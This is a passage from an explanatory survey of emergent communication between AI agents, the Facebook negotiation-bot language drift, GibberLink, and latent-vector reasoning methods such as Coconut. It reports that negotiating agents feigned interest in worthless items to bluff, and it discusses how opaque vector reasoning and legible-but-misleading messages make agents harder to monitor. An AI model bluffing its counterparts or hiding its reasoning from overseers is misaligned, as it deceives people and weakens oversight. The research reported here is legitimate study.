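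With 64 symbols each, the agents learned the training objects perfectly, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It used its two answers together as a code for the whole object, so 14 followed by 31 meant a red, filled triangle. The questioning agent got both attributes right in only 25.6% of test cases, because new objects had no code.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three questions, one for each attribute, and twelve answers, one for each value, but the agents still did not use them that way. The meaning of an answer now depended on the question and on whether it came in the first or second round. A compositional code appeared only when the researchers reduced the answers to four and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. One question then always asked for color and another for shape, and the answer 1 meant "blue" after the color question and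 "triangle" after the shape question. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. The test set had only about 13 objects, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the improvement.

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues showed that agents failed on new combinations of attribute values partly because there were few possible objects. In their experiments, a receiver had to reconstruct an object from a message of several symbols. Each object had two to four attributes, each with up to 100 possible values. The agents failed on new combinations when objects had two attributes of ten values each, but often got nearly all of them right when the two attributes had 100 values each, which makes 10,000 possible objects.

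The variety of combinations mattered as well as the number of examples. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from worlds of different sizes, so in the larger worlds each value appeared with a smaller share of the others. Accuracy on new combinations was 92.7% with 100 values per attribute, 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200. They also found that having many possible messages did no harm, contrary to what Kottur and colleagues had concluded from their small world.

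Yet the codes that handled new combinations were not especially compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues compared how compositional the codes were with how well they handled new combinations in 141 setups, and found a significant correlation in only four. In one setup, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Codes that scored high on this measure usually handled new combinations well, so this kind of structure appears to help, but agents could also succeed without it.

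They examined one successful code by shuffling parts of its messages. It used three symbols for two attributes:

- With only the third symbol intact, the receiver identified one attribute 89% of the time.
- With only the second intact, it identified the other attribute 68% of the time.
- The first symbol alone was almost useless, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy for that symbol's attribute to 100%.

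The first symbol resolved ambiguities left by the other two, as context tells an English reader which meaning of "bank" is intended. A more tangled code was just as successful with new objects, but no single symbol in it gave the receiver more than 8% accuracy on either attribute. Such a code must have regularities for the receiver to decode new messages, but a person cannot find them by looking at one symbol at a time.

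The main advantage of compositional codes was that new receivers learned them more easily. Chaabouni and colleagues kept trained senders fixed and trained new receivers to understand them. The correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, but only 0.35 for receivers of a different type. However, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) showed that, on some tasks, agents learned and extended non-compositional codes as well as compositional ones, or better.

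More recent papers mostly look for the conditions that produce structure. In human experiments, larger communities create more systematic languages, so researchers tried training populations of agents. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) describes the results as mixed, because codes often became no more structured unless researchers also made the agents diverse or had them imitate one another. The literature review in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a middle range in which compositional codes develop. A channel that is too narrow can't carry such codes, and agents with too much capacity can memorize instead. The review also cites an experiment in which receivers could signal that they had not understood. The agents became better at new combinations even though their code became less compositional, which agrees with the separation between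 generalization and compositionality that Chaabouni and colleagues found.

A low score might also mean that the code has a kind of structure the measure can't detect. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only symbols placed side by side, while human languages also combine meanings in other ways. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) adds measures of whether a code joins separate pieces end to end and how far it fuses several meanings into one piece. The English ending "-s" in "walks", for example, marks both person and tense. *Math Takes Two* (2026) gives agents eight symbols and tests whether the code they build extends to quantities they have not encountered, rather than comparing the code with a predefined grammar.

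### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. In a 2019 study, Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents would also use shorter messages for more common items. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 items, some far more common than others, with a message of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The best possible code would average 2.29 symbols per message, weighted by how often each item came up. English words, measured the same way, average 3.68.

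The agents' messages averaged 29.40 symbols, and the most common items had the longest messages. Many messages repeated the same symbol. To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues tested untrained agents. Untrained senders had no preference for long messages, but the trained agents' long messages produced more distinct internal states in untrained receivers than shorter codes did. Longer messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and the sender faced no penalty for length.

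When the researchers added a penalty for longer messages, the average length fell to 7.22 and common items got shorter messages. If the penalty was too large, the agents failed to communicate at all. Chaabouni and colleagues cite experiments in which human players also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

### Messages that have no effect

In a referential game, the receiver can learn which object is the target only from the messages, so success shows that it uses them. Success is less certain to show this in games where agents can also see and act for themselves. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish "positive signaling", in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from "positive listening", in which messages change what another agent does.

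In one set of experiments, pairs of agents were trained on games in which both acted at the same time and each agent's reward depended on both actions. Each round used a new table of rewards, which both agents could see. The agents exchanged symbols before acting, and one agent appeared to announce its next move. In the game with two actions, a standard measure of how much its symbols revealed about that move was 0.202, well above the level for random symbols.

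Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages they replaced with random symbols before delivery. The messages these agents sent could not affect anyone, but they were just as informative about the sender's next move, at 0.198. In the original setup, the researchers also calculated how each possible message would change the receiver's choice. The message made practically no difference in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

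The apparent announcements were a by-product of the agents' design. The same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so any feature that helped choose an action also influenced the message. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for the two outputs, the measure fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's move from the table of rewards.

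A researcher who checked only whether the symbols matched the sender's behavior would have concluded that these agents had a language. Lowe and colleagues consider it good evidence of communication if agents earn more reward with a channel than without one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' simulated cars meet this standard, because they collided less often when they had a channel. Lowe and colleagues warn against testing a trained agent just by cutting off its messages, because a network may perform worse on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is safer to swap one possible message for another and measure how the receiver's behavior changes.

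Even that test depends on what counts as listening. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which an agent that processes a message and then disregards it has still listened. Under that definition, an unchanged action does not show that the receiver failed to listen, so a researcher would also have to examine the receiver's internal vectors.

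## Facebook's negotiating chatbots, GibberLink and other "secret language" stories

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained agents on human conversations in English, unlike the agents in the signalling games, which started with meaningless symbols. The researchers then rewarded the agents for negotiating good deals. In some early runs the agents' English broke down. This was not an emergency, but by the end of July news outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI for inventing its own language.

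### The bargaining game

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built a game in which two players exchange messages to negotiate how to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items. These values add up to 10 points for each player, but they are set so that both players can't score 10. When one player signals that they have a deal, each separately records who gets what, and if the records differ, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

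In one game from the paper, the items were a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For its human opponent, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The agent asked for the book and the hat, and asked again when the person refused. The person then settled for the balls, so the agent scored 10 and the person 6.

To teach the agents English, Lewis and colleagues paid online workers to play against each other and collected 5,808 dialogues. They trained a network to predict each word of a dialogue from the words before it and one player's values, and then to predict the final division. The agent wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly because it compromised too easily.

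### Why the English drifted

In the next stage, two agents played each other, and training adjusted an agent's word choices according to its score. Lewis and colleagues used REINFORCE, the algorithm from the signalling games, which makes a choice more likely when it leads to a better result than average.

Suppose an agent has averaged 6 points and now makes a deal worth 10. The surplus of 4 becomes the reward for the last word of the dialogue. Each step back multiplies the reward by 0.95, so a word ten places earlier gets about 2.4.

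The reward depends only on the score, so "I'll take the book and the hat" and "book hat me me" earn the same reward if they lead to the same deal. English works best at first because both agents learned from human dialogues. But if training changes both agents, one can adapt to the other's odd phrasing. That phrasing then leads to good deals, so training reinforces it, and nothing in the reward favors ordinary English.

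Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that this happened in some initial experiments, which rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations, the agents "started using words in ways that people wouldn't". His co-author Dhruv Batra told the magazine Fast Co. Design that in such a code, for example, an agent could repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

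The paper mentions the drift only briefly and prints none of the garbled dialogue. The famous exchange comes from an article in The Atlantic of 20 June 2017, and the linguistics blog Language Log reprints it in the post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. An agent called Bob produces variations on "i can i i everything else", while Alice repeats a line about balls that ends in a long string of "to me". A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one still sometimes ended in a successful deal.

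The agents' matching records are some evidence that the words still carried information. Two books, one hat and three balls can be divided in 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways, so two agents choosing at random would seldom record the same division. But the agents could also have fallen into a habit, such as Alice always taking the balls, which would produce matching records whatever the messages were. Lowe and colleagues later advised swapping one message for another and measuring whether the receiver's behavior changes. That test would help settle the question, but Lewis and colleagues did not report running it on the garbled dialogues.

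Whether to call the bots' messages a language is partly a matter of taste. According to a Language Log post, people already use the word for the ones and zeros of "machine language", so it can also cover these messages. In the post's view, they probably didn't resemble a new human language, with its structure of words, phrases and sentences, but there was too little information to be sure.

### What the researchers changed

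Lewis and colleagues wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so a code that only two bots could use was no help. They made two changes to the training.

First, they let only one agent learn. Its partner was a fixed copy of the original imitation model, which had learned only from human dialogues. Strange phrasing was therefore more likely to confuse the partner and lower the learning agent's score. Second, after every four updates based on reward, they made one update based on the human dialogues, which pushed the agent's word choices back towards what people write.

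These measures limited the drift but did not remove it entirely. The researchers used perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, to measure how well each model predicted messages from real people. The imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the model trained with reward had 5.86, so the second was slightly less humanlike. Lewis and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect a change in bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

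The agents also became much better at bargaining. Against the imitation model, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. The researchers then added planning. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result. This version scored 8.3 to 4.2 against the imitation model. Against people it scored 4.6 to 4.2, but only 57.2% of those games ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model, because people often chose to get no points rather than give in. Few of the people appeared to realize they were talking to a machine.

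Another finding, about messages in clear English, has more bearing on safety. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving the item up. Anyone could read these messages, but they would also need to know the agent's private values to spot the bluff. In this experiment, legible messages were not enough to make the agents' behavior easy to monitor.

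### How the story grew

Facebook was the first to claim that the bots had a language. When it announced the research in June 2017, it explained that the researchers kept one agent fixed because otherwise the two "developed their own language for negotiating". Facebook presented this as a technical problem the researchers had dealt with, and the first press reports were fairly calm.

The tone of the coverage changed at the end of July, about two weeks after Elon Musk had called AI an existential threat in a widely reported speech. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some examples. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that the company had acted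 because "things got out of hand". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) lists other headlines, which said that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers had stopped the runs in which the agents misused English, changed the training and carried on. In a post on 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and noted that research on agents inventing their own languages went back decades, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). He wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI.

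The dates support the researchers. *Deal or No Deal?* described both the drift and the remedy in June, so the episode was over more than six weeks before the newspapers reported it as recent.

Some of the debunking was inaccurate too. The Register attributed the nonsense to a software bug that the researchers had found and fixed. But the program did what its reward specified, and the mistake was leaving English out of the reward. Unlike a fixed bug, this drift can return whenever agents train together for a goal that does not depend on people understanding them. Ryan Lowe, who later led the study of misleading measures of communication, made this point in an interview with The Register. He called such codes a "very general phenomenon" and saw no cause for concern.

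### GibberLink

In February 2025, a video of two voice agents switching from English to electronic chirps revived talk of a secret AI language. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the system, GibberLink, at a London programming contest run by ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. In the video, one agent calls a hotel to make a booking and another answers as the receptionist.

The forum post *Gibberlink* explains how the switch works. The agents start in ordinary speech. Each has a software function that it is instructed to use once it has identified the other party as an AI and the other has agreed to switch. The function ends the spoken call, and the agents continue over ggwave, a program by Georgi Gerganov that sends small amounts of data as sound. The agents were following a rule written by the developers, although Pidkuiko (2025), in *Two AI Agents on a Phone Call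 Realize They’re Both AI*, writes that they "decided to switch".

The chirps carry ordinary text. Computers store each letter as a standard pattern of eight bits, and a program can turn these patterns into tones. In a simplified scheme with 16 pitches numbered from 0 to 15, each pitch can stand for four bits. The letter "h" is 0110 1000, or 6 followed by 8, so the program would play pitch 6 and then pitch 8. The receiving program identifies the pitches, looks up the bits and recovers the "h".

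Gerganov published ggwave as open-source software, and anyone can read every message in the GibberLink video by playing it to ggwave's public web demo. The agents did not learn or adapt this code, and their language models still read and wrote words. A person on the line can't understand the tones by ear, just as with a fax machine, but if either end saves the text, there is a full record of the conversation.

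Some of GibberLink's mystery came from its promoters. ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink*, a page in the company's project showcase, calls the system "AI's secret language", although it also names the public program the system uses. TechRadar's headline, *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language*, gives a similar impression. eWeek's *GibberLink* more aptly compares the system to the dial-up modems of the 1980s, which also sent data over telephone lines as noise.

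### Google Translate and DALL-E 2

In its story about the Facebook bots, The Independent added that Google's translation system had also created its own language, and the World Economic Forum (2017) had made much the same claim. Both were describing the work of Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, who trained a single network on several language pairs, such as English with Japanese and English with Korean. The network could then translate between Japanese and Korean, although it had seen no examples of that pair. To find out how, the researchers plotted 9,978 of the network's internal vectors, recorded as it translated 74 sentences among the three languages. Translations of the same sentence clustered together whatever the language, which they took as evidence of an "interlingua", a shared representation of meaning. The network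 did not write or send messages in it, and the languages did not share it completely. In another model, many Portuguese-to-Spanish translations clustered separately and tended to be worse. Translating from Spanish to Japanese without examples of that pair scored 9.14 on a standard measure of quality, against 18.00 for going through English. When the researchers asked for a blend of two target languages, the output mostly switched from one to the other instead of producing something new.

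The DALL-E 2 story began with the image generator's poor spelling. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and got subtitles in gibberish. When they used pieces of the gibberish as new prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They concluded that the system seemed to have a hidden vocabulary, but their own results give reasons for doubt. A phrase that supposedly meant bugs produced them in only about half the images, the "birds" sometimes became flying insects when the prompt asked for a different style, and reliable phrases took a lot of searching to find. DALL-E 2 converts any string of letters into a vector and draws something from it, so anyone who tries enough nonsense will find strings that produce a familiar subject. Daras and Dimakis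 suspected that the vector for their nonsense phrase just happened to lie close to the one for "bird", but they could not check because they could only send prompts to the system. Even real words did not have stable roles in DALL-E 2, which often drew both meanings of an ambiguous noun in the same picture, as Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*.

### Drift, encoding, representation and artifact

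These stories use "language" for four different things, and a reader can check which one a new story is about. The Facebook bots' garbled English was drift, a change in how agents use human words when their training rewards only results. With drift, it helps to examine the training, including whether anything in it ties the words to their ordinary use. That question is also worth asking about the agents' dialects that made news in September 2026. GibberLink is a designed encoding with a specification, so anyone with the right program can read the messages.

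Google's interlingua is an internal representation, which only someone with access to the network's vectors can study. Finding one is unsurprising because every neural network represents its input in some way. Of the four cases, it is the closest to neuralese in that vectors carry the content, although the network used them to produce ordinary written translations. DALL-E 2's vocabulary is best explained as an artifact, a pattern that comes from how a system handles input it was never meant to receive. Researchers can test whether a nonsense word has a particular meaning by first writing down that meaning, then trying the word in many new prompts and counting the failures as well as the successes.

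## Coconut: a language model that feeds its vectors back to itself

Google's translation network held a shared representation in its vectors but still wrote out every translation. Coconut, which researchers at Meta and the University of California San Diego published in December 2024, works through a problem in vectors and writes only the answer. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) wanted models to reason without putting every step into words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, they argue that most words in written reasoning only make the text fluent, yet each takes about as much computation as a word that requires planning.

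Coconut is short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", and a "continuous thought" is one of the vectors that the model feeds back to itself. Coconut used far fewer tokens than written reasoning and scored much higher on one logic test, but it scored lower on arithmetic. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the vectors were responsible for its success at logic.

### A vector in place of a word

Where an ordinary language model draws a word and feeds back its embedding, Coconut feeds back the vector itself:

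1. The model reads the question, followed by a special marker that opens the vector mode.
2. The top layer produces a vector at the marker. The software passes this vector to the bottom layer as the next input, where a word's embedding would normally go.
3. The vector passes through all the layers, and the new vector at the top becomes the next input.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, six in the main tests, the software inserts a closing marker and the model writes its answer as text.

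The vector fits into the input because it has the same length as an embedding, and a normalization step keeps its numbers from growing too large. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when the model should stop, and it worked about as well as a fixed number of rounds.

Each round adds serial depth. The base model, GPT-2, has 12 layers, so with six vectors the computation runs through about 84 layers in sequence before the model writes anything. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, all of this is opaque depth, because the model produces no words along the way.

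### Removing the written steps in stages

A model that has only received word embeddings hasn't learned to use its own vectors as input. Hao and colleagues therefore started training with written reasoning and gradually removed it, adapting an earlier method that trained models to skip written steps.

One problem in their arithmetic data concerns a man whose grass grows half an inch a month. He cuts it back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay in a year? The written working has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and 100 × 3 = 300. With two vectors for each step, training goes like this:

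- In the initial stage, the model learns to write all four steps and the answer.
- In stage 1, two vectors replace the first step, and the model writes the other three.
- In stage 2, four vectors replace the first two steps.
- In stage 3, six vectors replace the first three steps, and the model writes only 100 × 3 = 300 and the answer.
- In the final stage, the model still has six vectors but writes only the answer.

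For the logic tests, one vector replaced each step, and there were six stages after the initial one.

Training corrects only the text that follows the vectors. In stage 1, for example, the two vectors are useful if they help the model write "2 ÷ 0.5 = 4" and the text after it. Backpropagation carries the correction back through the vectors, as it did through the messages between Foerster and colleagues' agents. The vectors don't have to encode "4 − 2 = 2", so, as Hao and colleagues point out, the model could learn a better representation of the step than the written one.

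The training stages were essential. A model trained only on the final stage got 14.4% of arithmetic problems right, slightly fewer than a model trained to answer without any working.

### Results on arithmetic and logic

Hao and colleagues used three sets of problems. GSM8k contains grade-school arithmetic word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories, with statements such as "Every terpus is a brimpus". ProsQA, which the researchers designed, asks which of two categories an individual belongs to, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An average ProsQA puzzle links 23 names and categories through 36 statements, and many of the links lead away from the answer.

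The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Coconut's token counts include its six vectors.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Direct answer, no working | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause markers instead of vectors | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
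| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |

On arithmetic, Coconut got twice as many problems right as the model that answered directly, but written reasoning scored almost nine percentage points higher than Coconut. Coconut was faster than written reasoning, taking 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. Using two vectors per step instead of one improved its accuracy, but using three made training unstable and the results slightly worse.

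On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. The model that wrote out its steps often started down a wrong path, then either invented a link that was not in the puzzle or ended at an irrelevant category.

### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues explained the ProsQA result by proposing that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once. To test this, they stopped the model after one or two vectors, made it continue in words, and recorded how likely it was to name each category first. In one puzzle, four categories were one step from the start. After one vector, the most likely was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, the most likely was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87, which is reached through a different first step, "grimpus". The model therefore had not committed to "lempus" after the first vector.

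The Coconut paper compared this to breadth-first search, a standard procedure that explores every path one step at a time instead of following one path to its end. Suppose one-way roads run from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and G to F, and the question is which of E and F a traveler starting at A can reach. A model that writes a single path has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it gets to D and can go no further.

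A vector can avoid the choice. Give each of the seven places its own position in a list of seven numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Breadth-first search then takes two steps:

1. Add every place one road away from A. The vector now has equal values for A, B and C, each 1/√3, or about 0.58, which keeps its overall length at 1.
2. Add every place one road further on. The vector has equal values for A, B, C, D and E, each 1/√5, or about 0.45.

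The value for E is now 0.45 and the value for F is 0, so the answer is E.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a transformer with only two layers can do this. They call a vector that combines several places a "superposition", a term borrowed from quantum mechanics. In their construction, the first layer collects the start and end of each road in the question. The second layer uses attention to match the current vector against the starting points and add the ends of the matching roads. A feed-forward layer then removes faint traces of other places and makes the remaining values equal.

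This method needs at most *D* vectors, where *D* is the greatest number of steps between two connected places. In the best known result for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of places. For a ProsQA puzzle of average size, *n*² is 529, while the longest solutions take six steps. But *n*² describes only how fast the number of steps grows, and no one has proved that written reasoning needs that many. Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work.

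They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in writing solved 83%. The comparison somewhat favors vectors, because the written examples in training showed only one correct path. A model could also write out a breadth-first search, listing B and C and then D and E, although this would take more tokens. The two-layer model's vectors resembled the embeddings of reachable categories more than those of other categories, as the theory predicts, and were closest to the embeddings of categories on the correct path.

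*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) later analyzed how training produces such vectors. These results show that a model can search this way, and that a small model trained for the purpose seems to do so. It is less certain whether the original Coconut did.

### Does the model use its vectors?

The first reason for doubt comes from Hao and colleagues' own results. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0%. A model trained in the same stages but given identical pause markers instead of vectors scored 96.6%, and one given nothing in place of the written steps scored 95.5%. Nearly all the improvement over answering directly therefore came from the staged training. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits models on these puzzles.

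Several groups then removed the vectors from trained models. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned four pretrained models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, to use Coconut on ProsQA. Removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the most likely category before the first vector and stayed so throughout. They concluded that the model had learned a shortcut, in which it computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it from vector to vector.

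Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that the model rarely needed any vectors on either logic test when they made it answer immediately. Hao and colleagues had reported that accuracy on ProsQA rose with the number of vectors, which seems to contradict this. In their test, however, a model with fewer vectors had to write out the remaining steps and could make mistakes in them.

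The apparent breadth-first search also has a simpler explanation, as it seems to come from the training curriculum. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated Hao and colleagues' measurements on a model that used pause markers instead of feeding vectors back. The probability of the correct categories rose from step to step just as it did in Coconut. When they kept the feedback but randomly mixed in material from other training stages, the pattern reversed.

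Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped vectors between questions, much as Lowe and colleagues recommended swapping messages between agents. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA and tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Swapping the written steps cut accuracy from at least 63% to between 24% and 43%, while swapping the vectors changed it by no more than 3.4 points. The vectors had little effect here, but the test was not demanding. GPT-2 can solve 94% of ProntoQA puzzles without any intermediate steps, so training put little pressure on the models to store useful information in the vectors, and the MMLU questions were of a different kind from the training puzzles.

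The vectors do matter on arithmetic. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, but on ProsQA it fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. They also gave the model a different problem and restored its vectors from the original one. This moved its output back towards the original answer, which is more direct evidence that the vectors carry information about the problem. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, a 2026 paper that defends the method, also draws much of its evidence from arithmetic. It reports causal effects in models of up to 8 billion parameters and concludes that the vectors have meanings that researchers can use to steer the answer.

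Even on arithmetic, a model may use its vectors without gaining much from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models on the same data to answer in three ways: directly, after written steps, or after vectors. With Coconut's method, the accuracy of direct answers was within one percentage point of the accuracy of answers after vectors. Answers after written steps were 19 points more accurate in GPT-2 and 29 points more accurate in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Learning all three modes together may have made the direct answers better than usual, or the vectors less useful.

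Models trained from scratch behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small ones on a simplified ProsQA and found that their vectors represented several possible next steps. Without the vectors, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because ordinary pretraining teaches a model to narrow its prediction to a single word in its last layers. The width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers, which fits the theory, since a sum of many categories needs enough dimensions to keep them distinct.

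The curriculum may matter as much as pretraining. The models trained from scratch learned to predict only the next step after each vector, while the original Coconut learned to write all the remaining steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) made a similar change to the early stages of Coconut's training and reused data from earlier stages in later ones. Accuracy on ProsQA was 93.6%, slightly below the original's, but fell to about 4% when the researchers added noise to the vectors.

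Scores of 4% and 13.8% are far below the 50% that guessing between the two options would give. The models had probably stopped naming either option, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the input was unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues described the same problem with cutting off an agent's messages. The fall in accuracy shows that these models depend on their vectors, but it can't show that the vectors contain a search.

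*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) locates the point in training where a GPT-2 Coconut goes wrong by testing, at each stage, how well the model responds to counterfactual changes. For reasoning of any given length, the model stopped responding properly at the stage where vectors had replaced all the written steps, or one stage earlier. A model with written reasoning remained responsive throughout.

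### The cost of training and the problem of scale

Coconut can't train on every position of a text at once, because the model has to compute each vector before it can compute the next. A training example with six vectors takes seven passes through the model. Storing earlier results in the KV cache avoids repeated work, but the passes still have to run one after another. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for one question, and replacing a thousand of them with vectors one for one would take 1,001 passes per training example.

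Using more vectors has not reliably improved Coconut's answers. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), its accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 31% and 33% as the number of vectors rose from 6 to 21, while its speed advantage shrank from 3.14 times to 1.38 times.

Coconut helped larger models less. Hao and colleagues tested it on GSM8k with two Llama models, using one vector per step. Accuracy rose from 26.0% with direct answers to 31.7% with Coconut in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% in the 8-billion-parameter model. They suspect that long pretraining on text makes it harder for large models to switch to vectors.

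Another explanation is that the vectors lose their content. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that Coconut's vectors for different questions became nearly identical after two steps, so they could hardly carry information about any particular question. Its own method keeps the vectors distinct by combining information from several sources in each one. Without this step, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.3%, well below the 61.6% of a version that used pause markers instead of vectors.

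### Later methods

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept the feedback but replaced the staged training. The researchers attributed Coconut's weakness at arithmetic to the stages, because a model that forgets something in one stage carries the error into the next. In CODI, the same model learns each problem in two ways at once. As the "teacher" it writes out the steps, and as the "student" it uses six vectors instead. Both then reach "The answer is:", and training moves the student's internal vectors at the colon closer to the teacher's in every layer. The researchers leave out the last written step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

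With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning, and ran about 2.7 times as fast. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was wider, at 55.6% against 61.6%. Removing CODI's vectors lowers accuracy only on the tasks where removing Coconut's does. Aswal and colleagues found that it fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic and did not change on ProsQA.

Soft Thinking, another method from 2025, requires no training. It feeds back a blend of word embeddings, each weighted by its word's probability. For the sentence about the cat, the next input would be 50% "mat", 30% "sofa" and 20% "roof". The blend preserves alternatives that would be lost by choosing one word, but in practice one word usually dominates. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how mixed the blends were in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The average entropy, a measure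 of uncertainty, was 0.18, compared with about 1.03 for the blend of "mat", "sofa" and "roof". Replacing a blend with its most likely word barely changed the model's internal vectors. The more even blends often combined punctuation marks or prepositions rather than alternative lines of reasoning.

Some newer methods reportedly outperform written reasoning. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to sample from many possible sequences of vectors, favoring those that lead to good answers with little computation. They report 9.5% higher accuracy than strong vector-based methods, with reasoning 27.2% shorter, and an advantage over written reasoning. Vectors may also suit narrower tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts and responses. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses them in a filter that scored 83.8 on a standard measure of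 accuracy, against 81.8 for plain Coconut, and performed about as well as a filter that writes out its reasoning.

Surveys such as the one by Chen and colleagues now classify this kind of feedback as a branch of latent reasoning. Most methods in this branch still train models on written reasoning steps, and researchers are trying to reduce that dependence. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), for example, changes the training data between stages so that the model develops its own intermediate vectors. Hao and colleagues expected that models would need to learn to reason in vectors during pretraining to beat written reasoning on all kinds of tasks.

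## Recurrent depth: models that run the same layers several times

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once for the same token, a design also known as recurrent depth. This gives it extra computing steps, which Coconut gets from the vectors it adds after the question. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, the idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly.

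A model with four layers might run the middle two three times. Each token's vector then passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4 before the model writes a word as usual. These eight steps make the model resemble an ordinary eight-layer one, but it has only four sets of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of eight.

### How the repeated block works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), which they named Huginn. It has eight layers and handles each token like this:

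1. Two opening layers turn the token into a vector that represents the input.
2. The software creates another vector, the "state", and fills it with random numbers.
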